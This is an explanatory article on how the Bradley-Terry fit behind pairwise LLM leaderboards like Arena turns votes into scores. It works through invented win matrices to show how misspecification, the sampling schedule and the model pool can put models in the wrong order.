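# What pairwise model leaderboards measure when the Bradley-Terry formula is wrong

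## How a leaderboard turns votes into scores

A pairwise leaderboard ranks language models from people's choices between two models' answers to the same question. The best-known example is Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of the research group LMSYS, and later became a company, for a time called LMArena. In 2026 Arena reported more than 82 million total votes and more than ten million users a month. It computes one score per model from these votes and sorts the models by score.

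The leaderboard computes scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces it back further, to Ernst Zermelo in 1929. The formula assumes that the probability of one model beating another follows a particular S-shaped curve in the difference between their scores. Voters may not choose that way. This raises three separate questions, which are whether the formula is false, whether its falsity puts models in the wrong order, and whether the uncertainty printed beside each score shows that there is a problem. For example, the formula can be false and still put every model in the right order.

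### One vote

A user types a prompt of their choice, and two unnamed models answer it side by side. The user votes for the better answer. The site then reveals the names and, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, draws a new pair for the next prompt. Arena calls each contest a battle. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the founders' paper on the platform's method, describes two further buttons, "tie" and "both are bad", for users who see no winner. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the user learns the names do not count.

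Arena also discards some votes before it computes scores. In July 2025 it capped the number of votes it keeps on the most frequently repeated prompts, which removes around 10% of all votes. It also drops conversations in which the user tried to make a model identify itself, which are less than 4%. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records these rules and a larger change in May 2026, when Arena began to count votes from battles that started as direct chats. It had been converting a tenth of its direct-chat sessions, in which a user talks to one model, into battles between two randomly drawn models. These battles skew toward longer and harder prompts, so Arena's choices partly determine what kind of question a score reflects.

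### From votes to scores

Give every model a score s. The Bradley-Terry formula for the probability that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

The curve that turns a score gap into a win probability is the link, and here the link is logistic. The same formula is simpler in terms of odds, the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing (a 75% chance is odds of 3 to 1):

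log [ P(A beats B) / P(B beats A) ] = s(A) − s(B)

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the log-odds that one model beats another equal the first model's score minus the second's. Adding the same constant to every score therefore changes no prediction.

Arena codes each vote as a number h, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a tie. If the formula gives a win probability of p, the penalty for that vote is −[h log p + (1 − h) log(1 − p)]. At a predicted chance of 90%, the penalty is about 0.11 for a win and 2.30 for a loss. Arena then chooses the scores with the smallest total penalty, which also make the observed votes most probable (maximum likelihood). Suppose there are only two models, and A wins 60 battles against B, loses 30 and ties 10. A's share is 65%, with each tie counted as half a win, and the fit sets the gap between their scores to the logarithm of 65/35.

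Fitting the Bradley-Terry model is a logistic regression in which each battle is a row with +1 for the left-hand model, −1 for the right-hand one and 0 for all the others, as in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). The regression can include other columns. When LMSYS added four for style (answer length and the amounts of three kinds of formatting), Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th. Since May 2026, several of Arena's leaderboards have also corrected for a bias toward the left-hand answer in battles that start from direct chat. These terms shift the log-odds but leave the logistic link unchanged.

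LMSYS first used Elo, the chess rating system, which adjusts two players' scores after each game and so gives recent games more weight. It moved to the current fit in December 2023. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) gives two reasons for the move. The operator has the full history of votes, and most models do not change over time. The fit assumes that each model's strength is fixed, so LMSYS began scoring two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 separately, and their scores came out 49 points apart.

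Those points belong to a scale that Arena took over from chess. The notebook code that *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reproduces sets it with three constants: a base of 10, a scale of 400 and a starting value of 1000. Every 400 points multiply the odds by ten, so that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

A gap of 10 points predicts a 51.4% win rate, 50 points 57.1%, 100 points 64%, 200 points 76% and 400 points 90.9%. The rescaling leaves every predicted probability unchanged, and Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil call it "purely cosmetic" in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*. But it makes small differences look large. In the sample output of *Arena-Rank*, the open-source package LMArena uses to compute its leaderboards, Gemini 2.5 Pro leads a 2025 dataset with 1124 points and the tenth model has 1061. That 63-point gap gives the first model a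 predicted 59% chance of beating the tenth.

Each score has a confidence interval, which runs from 1118 to 1131 for the leader in that output. Arena uses these intervals to calculate a "rank spread", the best and worst rank a model could hold.

### Scores add along a chain

Under the formula, the win rates of A against B and B against C determine the win rate of A against C, even if A and C have never met. The log-odds of A beating B are s(A) − s(B), and those of B beating C are s(B) − s(C). Adding them cancels s(B) and leaves s(A) − s(C), the log-odds of A beating C. Equivalently, the odds multiply. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, each gap is 100 points, so A is 200 points above C and must beat C 76% of the time. No set of scores can fit both 64% rates and a different rate for A against C, such as 70% or 85%.

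A new model can enter the table after battles against only some of the others, because the missing comparisons can be inferred through chains of shared opponents. Battles against models that have since left the display are also informative. If A and C both fought a retired model B, their records against B help estimate the gap between A and C. For this reason, Arena began including such battles in its displayed vote totals in August 2025.

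Additivity also lets the formula use far fewer numbers than a full table of win probabilities. Fang and colleagues count n(n − 1)/2 free quantities in such a table for n models, one for each pair. The formula has n − 1, one score per model with a single score fixed as the reference point. For 100 models, that is 99 numbers instead of 4,950. The scores can reproduce the whole table without loss only if voters behave additively.

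### The win matrix and the sampling schedule

Chiang and colleagues call the full table of pairwise probabilities the win matrix. Each entry is the probability that one model beats another, averaged over the site's prompts and voters, with ties counted as half wins. An entry can be estimated without the Bradley-Terry formula, from the share of wins in that pair's battles. The averaging can hide differences between topics. When Chiang and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge answers on small samples of Arena prompts, an earlier GPT-4 beat Llama-2-70b-chat 97% of the time on programming Python games and 53% on recommending movies.

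Here is an invented win matrix for four models. Each entry is the row model's win rate against the column model.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 65% | 70% | 85% |
| B | 35% | – | 60% | 80% |
| C | 30% | 40% | – | 55% |
| D | 15% | 20% | 45% | – |

A is the strongest and D the weakest by any reasonable standard. But given B's 60% against C and C's 55% against D, the formula predicts about 65% for B against D, and the true figure is 80%. Statisticians call this misspecification, meaning that no set of scores makes the formula reproduce the true win probabilities in the table.

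The win matrix depends on the models, prompts and voters, while the operator controls the sampling schedule, which is how often voters see each pair. In the platform's first year, Chiang and colleagues concentrated votes on pairs of similar strength, where the winner was harder to establish. Under the April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, public models typically have equal chances of selection, with extra battles for new and leading ones. Only a fifth of battles must be between two public models, so a large share could involve an unreleased one.

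To offset its uneven schedule, Arena gives less weight to each battle between pairs it samples more often. Chiang and colleagues divide each vote's penalty by the probability of drawing that pair, so a pair with ten times the battles does not get ten times the influence. Arena concludes in its policy that scores "remain unbiased" however it sets the sampling probabilities. If the Bradley-Terry formula is true, this is hardly in doubt, since the votes on every pair point to the same underlying scores and the schedule affects only how quickly the estimates settle. That guarantee is lost if the formula is false. Weighting also cannot replace the missing votes on a pair that never met, such as a retired model and a rival that arrived later.

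### How much order the votes must have

The logistic curve is the strictest of several assumptions one might make about a win matrix. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) gives the usual nesting, in which each looser assumption allows every matrix that a stricter one allows, and others.

A slightly looser assumption than Bradley-Terry's is that every model has one score and all pairs share one increasing curve, but the curve need not be logistic. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a version in 1927 that uses the cumulative normal curve. The two curves give almost the same predictions for close pairs. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A beats C 76.0% of the time under the logistic curve and 76.3% under the normal one. The difference matters more for lopsided pairs. If both rates are 90%, C beats A 1.2% of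 the time under the logistic curve and 0.5% under the normal one. This is the mildest way for the Bradley-Terry formula to fail, because each model still has a single score and only the curve is wrong.

Strong stochastic transitivity is a still looser assumption that drops the shared curve. It requires only that the models can be ordered so that a higher one does at least as well as a lower one against every opponent. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) contains a short proof that any increasing curve has this property. If A scores above B and B above C, the score gap between A and C is at least as large as the gap between A and B, so A's win rate against C is at least as high as its win rate against B. The converse is false, because the four-model table satisfies strong transitivity, as each column shows, but no shared curve of any shape can produce it. A beats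 B by more than C beats D, so the gap between A and B must exceed the gap between C and D. Adding the gap between B and C to both shows that the gap between A and C must exceed the gap between B and D, so A should beat C more often than B beats D. But A beats C only 70% of the time, and B beats D 80%.

In such a table, the same score gap corresponds to different win rates for different pairs. A pair's log-odds can be written as its score gap times a positive number, the pair's decisiveness, which the Bradley-Terry formula assumes is equal for all pairs. Ties alone can make decisiveness differ between pairs. Suppose that in each of two pairs the stronger model wins 70% of the votes that name a winner, but the first pair ties in 10% of battles and the second in half of them. The half-win rule gives win rates of 68% and 60%, or score gaps of 131 and 70 points. Fang and colleagues list formulas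 that treat a tie as a separate outcome, including those of Rao and Kupper and of Davidson. Arena avoids ties in its direct-chat battles by leaving out those in which the user skips the vote.

Under weak stochastic transitivity, the models can be ordered so that a higher one wins at least half its direct votes against any lower one. The margins can be any size. Suppose A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 75%, and A beats C 60%. The order A, B, C meets the condition, even though B does better than A against C. Unequal decisiveness can break strong transitivity but not weak transitivity, because a positive multiplier never changes which model wins a pair.

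Votes can also form a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. No ranking of the three matches all the head-to-head results, whatever link or multipliers the formula uses. If each pair has equal weight, the fit gives all three models the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

These failures can occur even when the votes are sound. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students relabel 160 battles after checking the answers' facts. The crowd agreed with the students 73% to 83% of the time, compared with 79% to 90% agreement between the students themselves. That is decent evidence that Arena's voters are paying attention, but it doesn't show that their preferences fit a logistic scale, since careful voters with different tastes can together produce a cycle. Collecting more votes won't fix a false formula either. It makes each entry of the win matrix more precise,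 so any mismatch with the formula becomes easier to see. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) rejected the formula on an Arena dataset with around 23,000 votes per model.

### The average win rate

Models can be ordered without a link by their average win rate, also called the Borda score. This is a model's mean probability of beating the other models, each counted equally. In the four-model table, the averages are 73% for A, 58% for B, 42% for C and 27% for D.

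These averages agree with the order from A to D, as they must under strong transitivity, because a model that does at least as well as another against every opponent cannot have a lower average. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) notes this agreement for a broad class of assumptions. Weak transitivity does not guarantee it. In the three-model example, A beats both rivals head to head and averages 57.5%, while B loses to A but beats C heavily and averages 60%. Whether A or B is the better model depends on whether a ranking should favour direct contests or results against the whole field, which no number of votes can settle.

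## What the fitted scores measure when the formula is false

A Bradley-Terry fit gives every model a score even when voters don't behave as the formula assumes, and the scores still settle on fixed values as votes accumulate. These best-fitting scores, which statisticians call pseudo-true values, depend on the win matrix and also on which pairs the operator shows voters and which models are in the pool.

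### Where the fit settles

Write q_ij for the share of all battles that are between models i and j, and P_ij for the win-matrix entry, the true probability that i beats j. Let θ_i be model i's score and σ the logistic curve. With unlimited votes, the average penalty per vote approaches

L(θ) = −Σ q_ij [ P_ij log σ(θ_i − θ_j) + P_ji log σ(θ_j − θ_i) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs. The fit looks for the scores that make L smallest, and there is only one such set. Tang and colleagues calculate how the penalty curves as the scores change. A battle with predicted win probability p contributes p(1 − p) times the square of the change in the gap between its two models. That is never negative, so L is shaped like a bowl. The only direction in which the bowl is flat is the one that adds the same constant to every score.

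The fit needs two conditions to converge to a single set of scores. Chains of battles must connect all the models, because otherwise nothing determines the gap between two groups that never meet. No model may win or lose every battle, because its score would then go to plus or minus infinity. If both conditions hold, the fit converges even when the formula is false, because the likelihood still has a single peak (Xing 2026, *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*).

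The best-fitting scores minimize L. For any scores, L equals the lowest penalty that any predictions could achieve plus a weighted sum of Kullback-Leibler divergences, one for each pair. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how far a predicted probability is from the true one, and each pair's weight is q_ij, its share of battles. If the formula is true, some set of scores makes every divergence zero, so the weights don't affect the fit. If it is false, reducing the errors on some pairs leaves larger errors on others, and the weights determine the trade-off.

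### The balance condition

At the bottom of the bowl, a tiny change in any one score leaves L unchanged. The derivative of log σ(x) is 1 − σ(x), and the derivative of log σ(−x) is −σ(x). A small rise in θ_i therefore changes the term for the pair i, j at the rate

−q_ij [ P_ij (1 − σ(θ_i − θ_j)) − P_ji σ(θ_i − θ_j) ]

Since P_ij and P_ji add up to 1, this simplifies to −q_ij (P_ij − σ(θ_i − θ_j)). Adding up over all of model i's opponents and setting the total to zero gives the balance condition:

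Σ_j q_ij ( P_ij − σ(θ_i − θ_j) ) = 0, for every model i

The fit predicts the same total number of wins for each model, over all its battles, as the model actually gets. The predicted and actual numbers of wins against a particular opponent can differ.

The same condition describes the equilibrium of Elo, the rating system that LMSYS used first. After each game, Elo changes a model's rating by an amount proportional to the result minus the predicted result. The balance condition holds when the expected change is zero for every model. Tang and colleagues therefore treat the long-run Elo ratings and the Bradley-Terry fit as having the same target.

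The errors cancel in the invented four-model win matrix. The second column below gives its true win rates, and the third gives the predictions from the best-fitting scores when every pair of models is compared equally often.

| Pair | True win rate of the first model | Fitted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 65% | 63% |
| A against C | 70% | 74% |
| A against D | 85% | 83% |
| B against C | 60% | 63% |
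| B against D | 80% | 74% |
| C against D | 55% | 63% |

A's fitted win rate is 2 percentage points too low against B, 4 too high against C and 2 too low against D. D's is 2 points too high against A, 6 too high against B and 8 too low against C. On the Arena scale, the fitted gaps are 90 points from A to B, 95 from B to C and 90 from C to D. Someone who read the last gap as a head-to-head forecast would expect C to beat D almost two times in three, but C wins only slightly more than half the time.

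For a given schedule, the scores therefore depend on the votes only through each model's total wins. Suppose that A's win rate against B rises from 65% to 75%, B's against C rises from 60% to 70%, and A's against C falls from 70% to 60%. Each model gains ten percentage points against one rival and loses ten against the other, so under the equal schedule its total wins and its score stay the same. A large enough shift of this kind would make C beat A more than half the time without changing any score.

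### When the fitted order matches the average win rate

Tang and colleagues use the balance condition to prove that under a uniform schedule, where every pair is equally likely to meet, the best-fitting scores put the models in the same order as their average win rates. The proof is short. With equal shares, q_ij cancels from the balance condition, which becomes

Σ_j P_ij = Σ_j σ(θ_i − θ_j)

Counting an imaginary battle of model i against itself adds ½ to each side. The right-hand side is then f(θ_i), where f(x) = Σ_j σ(x − θ_j) and the sum includes every model. The function f is the same for all models and increases with x, so one model has more total wins than another exactly when it has a higher score.

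The argument extends to a schedule in which each model i has its own rate q_i and a pair's share of battles is proportional to q_i q_j. Dividing model i's balance condition by q_i again leaves a single increasing function for all models, f(x) = Σ_j q_j σ(x − θ_j). The fitted scores therefore rank models by a win rate that weights each opponent j by q_j and includes the imaginary self-battle with weight q_i. The proof depends on all the ranked models meeting their opponents in the same proportions.

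The guarantee about the order also depends on the logistic curve. With another curve, the derivative of the penalty has an extra factor that varies from pair to pair. With Thurstone's normal curve, an error on a pair with a predicted win rate of 90% counts about 22% more than the same error on an even pair. The fitted totals then no longer match the actual ones, and the guarantee no longer holds. The logistic fit therefore has this advantage even when voters follow the normal curve.

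Under strong stochastic transitivity, the order by average win rate is the true order. Together, the two results imply that a leaderboard with a uniform schedule and enough votes ranks the models correctly whenever strong transitivity holds. This includes every case where voters share an increasing curve that is not logistic. The Bradley-Terry fit can therefore get the order right even when its formula is wrong, but its predicted win rates can still be wrong, as the errors in the four-model table show.

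Weak transitivity does not give this protection. In the three-model example where A beats both rivals but B has the higher average, the fitted scores rank B first under a uniform schedule. An uneven schedule can rank models in the wrong order even under strong transitivity. Tang and colleagues construct a five-model case in which it reverses two models no matter how many votes come in.

Arena's schedule was uneven in the data they examined, which covered about 1.5 million battles between 129 models. They estimated scores from a random half of the battles, then correlated the scores of the two models in each battle of the other half. If each model had been drawn independently at its own rate, that correlation would have been about zero. It was 0.37, which means strong models met each other more often than they would have by chance. The figure is close to the 0.40 they found for online chess,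 where players look for opponents of their own strength.

LMSYS's early practice of concentrating votes on similar models would produce this. Turnover would too, even if each day's draw is uniform, because a model mostly meets its contemporaries, which tend to be of similar strength. Arena's present schedule is typically uniform across public models, which removes the first cause but not the second. Arena's policy also requires every battle to include a public model. By itself, this doesn't distort the order of the public models, because they can all still face the same mix of public and unreleased opponents. Pooling votes over months in which models come and go is a more serious departure from the theorem's conditions, since it gives older and newer models different opponents.

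### Log-odds around a loop

The errors in the four-model table come from log-odds that are not additive. Xing's exact test is to take any loop of models, such as A to B to C and back to A, and add the log-odds of each model beating the next. Some set of scores reproduces the win probabilities exactly if and only if this sum is zero for every loop. If such scores exist, each log-odds is a score gap, and the gaps cancel around the loop. Conversely, if every sum is zero, any two routes between a pair of models give the same gap, so one can start from any model and build consistent scores.

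When every pair has met, checking loops of three models is enough to test the formula. In the four-model table, the sum around A, B and C is 0.62 + 0.41 − 0.85 = 0.18. Around B, C and D it is 0.41 + 0.20 − 1.39 = −0.78, or about 136 Arena points away from zero. For the formula to hold with 100 models, voters would have to satisfy 4,851 independent conditions, one for each pair beyond the 99 that the scores can always match.

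A loop can fail to close because voters are more decisive about some pairs than others, even when every majority agrees with a single ranking, as in the four-model table, where the order is A, B, C, D. Xing's explanation is that voters examine some comparisons closely and others superficially, so the same difference in quality produces a lopsided vote in one pair and a near-even vote in another. Equal attention to every pair would only stretch or shrink the scores, and the loops would still close.

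The loop test can also pass when the scores measure more than quality. Suppose voters favour familiar formatting, and this adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of each model that uses it. Xing points out that these additions cancel around every loop. The Bradley-Terry formula would then be exactly true, and the scores would measure quality and formatting together. The test checks only whether one number per model is enough to describe the votes, whatever that number represents.

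When the loops do not close, the size of the win margins determines how simple the outcome is. Close to even odds, the logistic curve is almost a straight line, σ(x) ≈ ½ + x/4. If we substitute this on both sides of the balance condition and write ℓ_ij for the true log-odds of i beating j, the condition becomes

Σ_j q_ij ( ℓ_ij − (θ_i − θ_j) ) = 0, for every model i

These are the equations for the scores that minimise Σ q_ij (ℓ_ij − (θ_i − θ_j))², an ordinary weighted least-squares problem. Xing proves that the best-fitting scores approach this solution as the log-odds shrink, with an error on the order of the cube of the log-odds. The fit projects the table of log-odds onto the nearest table that has no open loops, and the schedule determines how distance is measured.

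If every pair meets equally often, a model's approximate score is its mean log-odds against all the models, counting zero against itself. For the four-model table, this gives gaps of 88, 97 and 99 points, compared with 90, 95 and 90 from the exact fit. The approximation is worst for D, which loses 85% of its battles with A and 80% with B. Margins are much smaller at the top of a real leaderboard. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Arena's first-ranked model had a 58% win rate against the twentieth. At 58%, the straight-line approximation is off by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

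The projection splits each log-odds into a score gap and a remainder. The remainders cancel at every model. In the equal-weight solution, for example, A's are +0.11 against B, −0.22 against C and +0.10 against D, which sum to zero apart from rounding. Xing calls the remainders the cyclic part of the votes, and the fit discards all of it. This can change the order of the models, and Xing gives a three-model example where the majority in every pair supports one order but the fit returns another. Xing also finds a cyclic part in real Arena votes that is too large to be sampling noise.

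### How the schedule and the pool change a score

Suppose the operator of the four-model leaderboard shows voters only neighbouring pairs, A against B, B against C and C against D, because these are the closest contests. Since these pairs form no loops, the fit matches all three win rates exactly. The gaps are 108, 70 and 35 points, compared with 90, 95 and 90 under the equal schedule. A's lead over D falls from 275 points to 213, and the predicted chance of A beating D falls from 83% to 77%, further from the true 85%. The voters and models are the same in both cases and both fits have unlimited votes, so the choice of pairs alone determines whether C appears much better than D or only slightly better.

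Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) state the general problem in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*. If the formula is false and the operator makes no adjustment, frequently sampled pairs have more influence on the fit, so different sampling policies can produce different scores and rankings from the same preferences. Collecting more votes doesn't remove these differences, because the scores converge to different values under different policies.

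The list of models has a similar effect, even under a uniform schedule. Every model on the list adds a term to every other model's balance condition. In the four-model table, B beats C 60% of the time, which on its own would be a gap of 70 points. The fitted gap depends on the company:

| Pool, every pair equally often | Fitted gap between B and C |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 61 points |
| A, B, C, D | 95 points |
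| A, B, C, D and an identical copy of D | 116 points |

Voters' preferences between B and C are the same in every row. B beats D far more often than C does, so each copy of D adds an opponent against whom B does well and C does not. B and C stay in the same order because the table satisfies strong transitivity. When strong transitivity fails, a new model can reverse the order of two others, because under a uniform schedule the order depends on each model's average win rate, and that average includes its win rate against the new model.

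Hays and colleagues study the same disturbance when the formula is true and call it the "new competitor" effect. They prove that with s votes on each pair, it changes any model's chance of winning by at most an amount proportional to 1/√s, so it vanishes as votes accumulate. They distinguish it from the effect in earlier work on voters with differing preferences, where copies of a model can affect the ranking because the formula is false. That effect does not shrink with more votes. The 116-point gap in the last row is the value for unlimited votes.

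Arena's pool of models keeps changing. Between 1 and 26 October 2026, Arena added five models to its text leaderboard alone. Retired models stay in the fit, so the pool that determines a score is larger than the list a visitor sees. The mix of votes changes too. When Arena began counting battles from direct chat in May 2026, it warned that scores might shift slightly as it added votes from the preceding months. If the formula were true and the models' strengths fixed, changing the pool would change the gaps between existing models only by sampling noise. If the formula is false, a model's lead over a rival can change even if neither model has changed and voters still judge the two the same way.

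### Weighting votes to fix the target

The founders' method of dividing each vote's penalty by the probability of drawing its pair is called inverse-probability weighting, and it removes the influence of the schedule. In the balance condition, each pair's share q_ij is then multiplied by 1/q_ij, and what remains is

Σ_j ( P_ij − σ(θ_i − θ_j) ) = 0, for every model i

which is the condition for a uniform schedule. The operator can sample new or closely matched models as often as it likes, and with enough votes the fit still converges on the scores that equal sampling would have given.

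Chiang and colleagues define a model's true score as the best-fitting one when all pairs are equally likely. They allow for the formula being false, and cite classical results by Peter Huber and Halbert White on how fits behave in that case. Their formula for the scores differs slightly from their practice, because it uses one fixed probability per pair, while their sampling rule updated the probabilities as votes came in. Sargent and colleagues instead divide by the probability that applied when each battle took place, which accounts for these changes directly.

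It is unclear whether Arena now weights battles by pair or by model. In July 2025 Arena announced that it was weighting battles "inversely proportionally to how frequently they appear", to compensate for new models with few votes and retired ones that can gain no more. That sounds like a weight for each pair. But LMArena's announcement of the Arena-Rank package describes a feature for "fair treatment of models for which we have fewer battles", which would also fit a weight for each model. The sample code in that announcement passes no weighting option, so it doesn't show which one Arena uses.

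If the weight came from the two models' vote totals, a battle between two rarely sampled models would count for more. This would recover the uniform target only if each pair's share of battles were proportional to the product of the two totals. The correlation of 0.37 between opponents' scores shows that Arena's battles did not have that pattern. Battles between models of similar strength would therefore keep too much influence relative to battles between strong and weak models.

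If the weights are per pair and every pair has met, the uniform-schedule theorem applies to Arena's plain fit. The leaderboard then ranks the models by average win rate, and the logistic curve only converts the averages into points. This result doesn't carry over to fits with extra terms for style or position. Those terms shift the prediction by different amounts for different models, so no single function f turns scores into win totals.

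Arena's promise that its scores remain "unbiased" under any sampling probabilities is therefore correct in a limited sense, provided that the weights are per pair and every pair has some chance of meeting. The scores then estimate a fixed target, the best-fitting scores with equal weight per pair. But equal weighting is a choice that makes a contest between two obscure models count as much as one between the two leaders, and the target still changes whenever the pool of models changes. Weighting also adds noise. If one pair has 100 battles and another has 10,000, each vote on the first pair counts 100 times as much, so a few unusual voters there can move the scores. Arena reported wider confidence intervals and more ties after its 2025 change.

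Weighting still cannot make up for a pair that was never compared. In the neighbours-only schedule, the fit puts A 213 points above D however the three compared pairs are weighted.

Raw win rates are no substitute for fitted scores in that situation. Under the neighbours-only schedule, B wins 35% of its battles with A and 60% with C, and C wins 40% with B and 55% with D. If these pairs meet equally often, B and C both win 47.5% overall, although B has harder opponents and wins most of its battles with C. The fit accounts for the opponents' strength and puts B 70 points ahead. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) notes that when some pairs have not met, the order by win rate can differ from the Bradley-Terry order even if the formula is true. The formula's main contribution on an incomplete table is the adjustment for opponents, which is also the part that depends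 most on the formula being right.

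## Three ways a ranking can come out in the wrong order

With unlimited votes there is no sampling noise, so if two models are still in the wrong order, the cause must be the formula, the schedule, or what we mean by the right order. The examples below gradually loosen the conditions. Voters first share a single curve that is not logistic, then share no curve but still satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, and finally violate strong transitivity too. Scores are in the units of the fit, where one unit is 174 Arena points.

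### The right kind of scores on the wrong curve

Suppose voters choose exactly as Thurstone described, with the cumulative normal curve in place of the logistic one. The operator shows them only four pairs from five models, A to E. D beats B, E beats D and C beats E, each 80% of the time. A beats B 98.5% of the time.

These pairs form a line from A through B, D and E to C, with no loops, so a logistic fit can match all four win rates. If a model has only one opponent, the fit sets the gap between them to reproduce their win rate exactly. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia prove this in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (2020) for any continuous, strictly increasing curve. A and C have one opponent each, and once they are set aside, so do B and E.

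On the logistic curve, an 80% win rate corresponds to a gap of 1.39, so three such gaps put C 4.16 above B. That is slightly less than the 4.18 gap for a 98.5% win rate. On the normal curve, which the voters actually follow, an 80% win rate corresponds to a gap of 0.84, so three such gaps total 2.52. That is more than the 2.17 gap for a 98.5% win rate.

| Model | True score (normal curve) | Fitted score (logistic curve) |
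|---|---|---|
| C | 2.52 | 4.16 |
| A | 2.17 | 4.18 |
| E | 1.68 | 2.77 |
| D | 0.84 | 1.39 |
| B | 0 | 0 |

A ranks first on the leaderboard, about 4 Arena points ahead of C. If voters ever compared A and C directly, C would win about 64% of the time.

The two curves convert extreme win rates into different rating gaps. On the logistic curve the odds multiply, so three 80% steps, each with odds of 4 to 1, give odds of 64 to 1, or a 98.46% win rate. On the normal curve the same three steps give 99.42%. A record of 98.5% against B is therefore worth slightly more than three 80% steps on the logistic curve but only about 2.6 on the normal curve. Any win rate for A against B between 98.46% and 99.42% would produce the same reversal.

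No one could detect the mistake from the votes, because the logistic and normal curves both fit the four pairs perfectly and differ only on pairs that nobody has judged. A normal fit would put C above A, which is correct here but would be wrong if the same votes came from logistic voters. A method that doesn't assume a particular curve cannot determine the order of A and C from these four pairs.

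Adding pairs corrects the order. If every pair plays equally often, the fit ranks models by average win rate, which is 85% for C and 74% for A, and places C 103 points ahead. Adding only A against C, with as many battles as each of the other pairs, is also enough. C then leads by 93 points, and the fit misses each of the five win rates by less than one percentage point. About one A–C battle for every 460 on each other pair brings the two level. So few are enough because A's mistaken lead was tiny and because changing the rating gap in a lopsided pair barely changes the predicted win rate. Removing A's lead lowers the fit's prediction for A against B only from 98.50% to 98.47%.

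### A 60% winner placed far below the loser

Tang and colleagues give a harsher example in which voters share no curve. Each entry is the row model's win rate against the column model.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 2 | 1% | – | 60% | 70% | 99% |
| 3 | 1% | 40% | – | 60% | 99% |
| 4 | 1% | 30% | 40% | – | 51% |
| 5 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 49% | – |

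The order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 satisfies strong transitivity, which can be checked by reading down each column. But no shared increasing curve could produce the table, for the same reason as with the invented four-model table. Under such a curve, model 2 would have to beat model 4 more often than model 3 beats model 5, yet model 2 beats model 4 70% of the time and model 3 beats model 5 99% of the time.

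Voters see four pairs equally often: 1 against 2, 2 against 4, 4 against 5, and 3 against 5. These pairs again form a line, so the fit reproduces all four rates and the scores follow by addition. With model 5 at zero, model 4 is at 0.04 because it beats model 5 in 51% of votes. Model 2 is 0.85 above model 4, at 0.89. Model 3 wins 99% of its votes against model 5, which puts it at 4.60. Model 1 is the same distance above model 2, at 5.48. The ranking is 1, 3, 2, 4, 5.

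Model 2 beats model 3 in 60% of their battles, yet the fit places it 644 Arena points lower and predicts that model 3 would win 97.6% of the time. Models 2 and 3 are equally good at beating model 5, but only model 3 has battles against it. The fit rates model 2 by its 70% win rate against model 4, which is barely better than model 5, and so predicts that model 2 would beat model 5 only 71% of the time.

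Changing the curve does not correct the order. With the normal curve, the fit still ranks model 3 above model 2 and predicts that model 3 wins 96% of their matches. Reweighting the votes does not help either, since the four pairs already have equal weight and the fit matches them all. The usual error bars would not reveal the mistake, because the bootstrap intervals that Tang and colleagues computed for this example separate the two models in the wrong order.

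Noothigattu and colleagues prove a guarantee, which they call Pareto efficiency, that holds for every strictly increasing curve. If one model wins most of its battles with another, and has more wins and fewer losses than the other against every third model, then the fit does not rank it lower. This does not rule out the wrong order here, because the condition compares counts of votes, and model 3 has many wins over model 5 while model 2 has none. If every pair of models fights the same number of battles, a higher win rate means more wins and fewer losses. A model that beats another directly and does strictly better against every other opponent then cannot be ranked below it, even when the operator has picked the wrong curve.

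When every pair of models plays equally often, the ranking in Tang and colleagues' example is in the right order. Model 2 wins 57.5% of its games and model 3 wins 50%. The logistic fit places model 2 about 65 points ahead, which predicts that it beats model 3 59% of the time.

The simple repair that worked for A and C fails here. Suppose the operator adds 2 against 3 to the schedule, with as many battles as every other scheduled pair. Models 2, 4, 5 and 3 then form a loop, and each of them is in two of its pairs. Each model's errors have to cancel, so with equal sampling the error is the same from each model to the next around the loop, at 11 percentage points.

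| Pair in the loop | True win rate of the first model | Fitted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 against 5 | 99% | 88% |
| 4 against 5 | 51% | 62% |
| 2 against 4 | 70% | 81% |
| 3 against 2 | 40% | 51% |

Model 3 is still 7 points ahead of model 2, which beats it head to head. Model 2 would rank higher only if voters saw that pair about 13% more often than each of the other pairs. If the operator then gave every sampled pair equal weight, as Arena's founders did, the extra battles would no longer give that pair more influence, and model 3 would move back ahead of model 2.

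### The majority winner in second place

Sampling all pairs equally is the strongest repair an operator has, but Xing gives an example with three models where it fails. The log-odds are ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C, where ε is a small positive number, so A beats both rivals. With equal sampling, the scores relative to C are about 8/3 ε for A and 10/3 ε for B, so B ranks first. These scores are approximations for small ε, but Xing notes that the exact fit gives the same order at ε = 0.4. The win rates are then 60%, 60% and 88%, and B leads A by about 21 Arena points. The fit predicts that B would beat A 53% of the time, but A actually wins 60% of the time.

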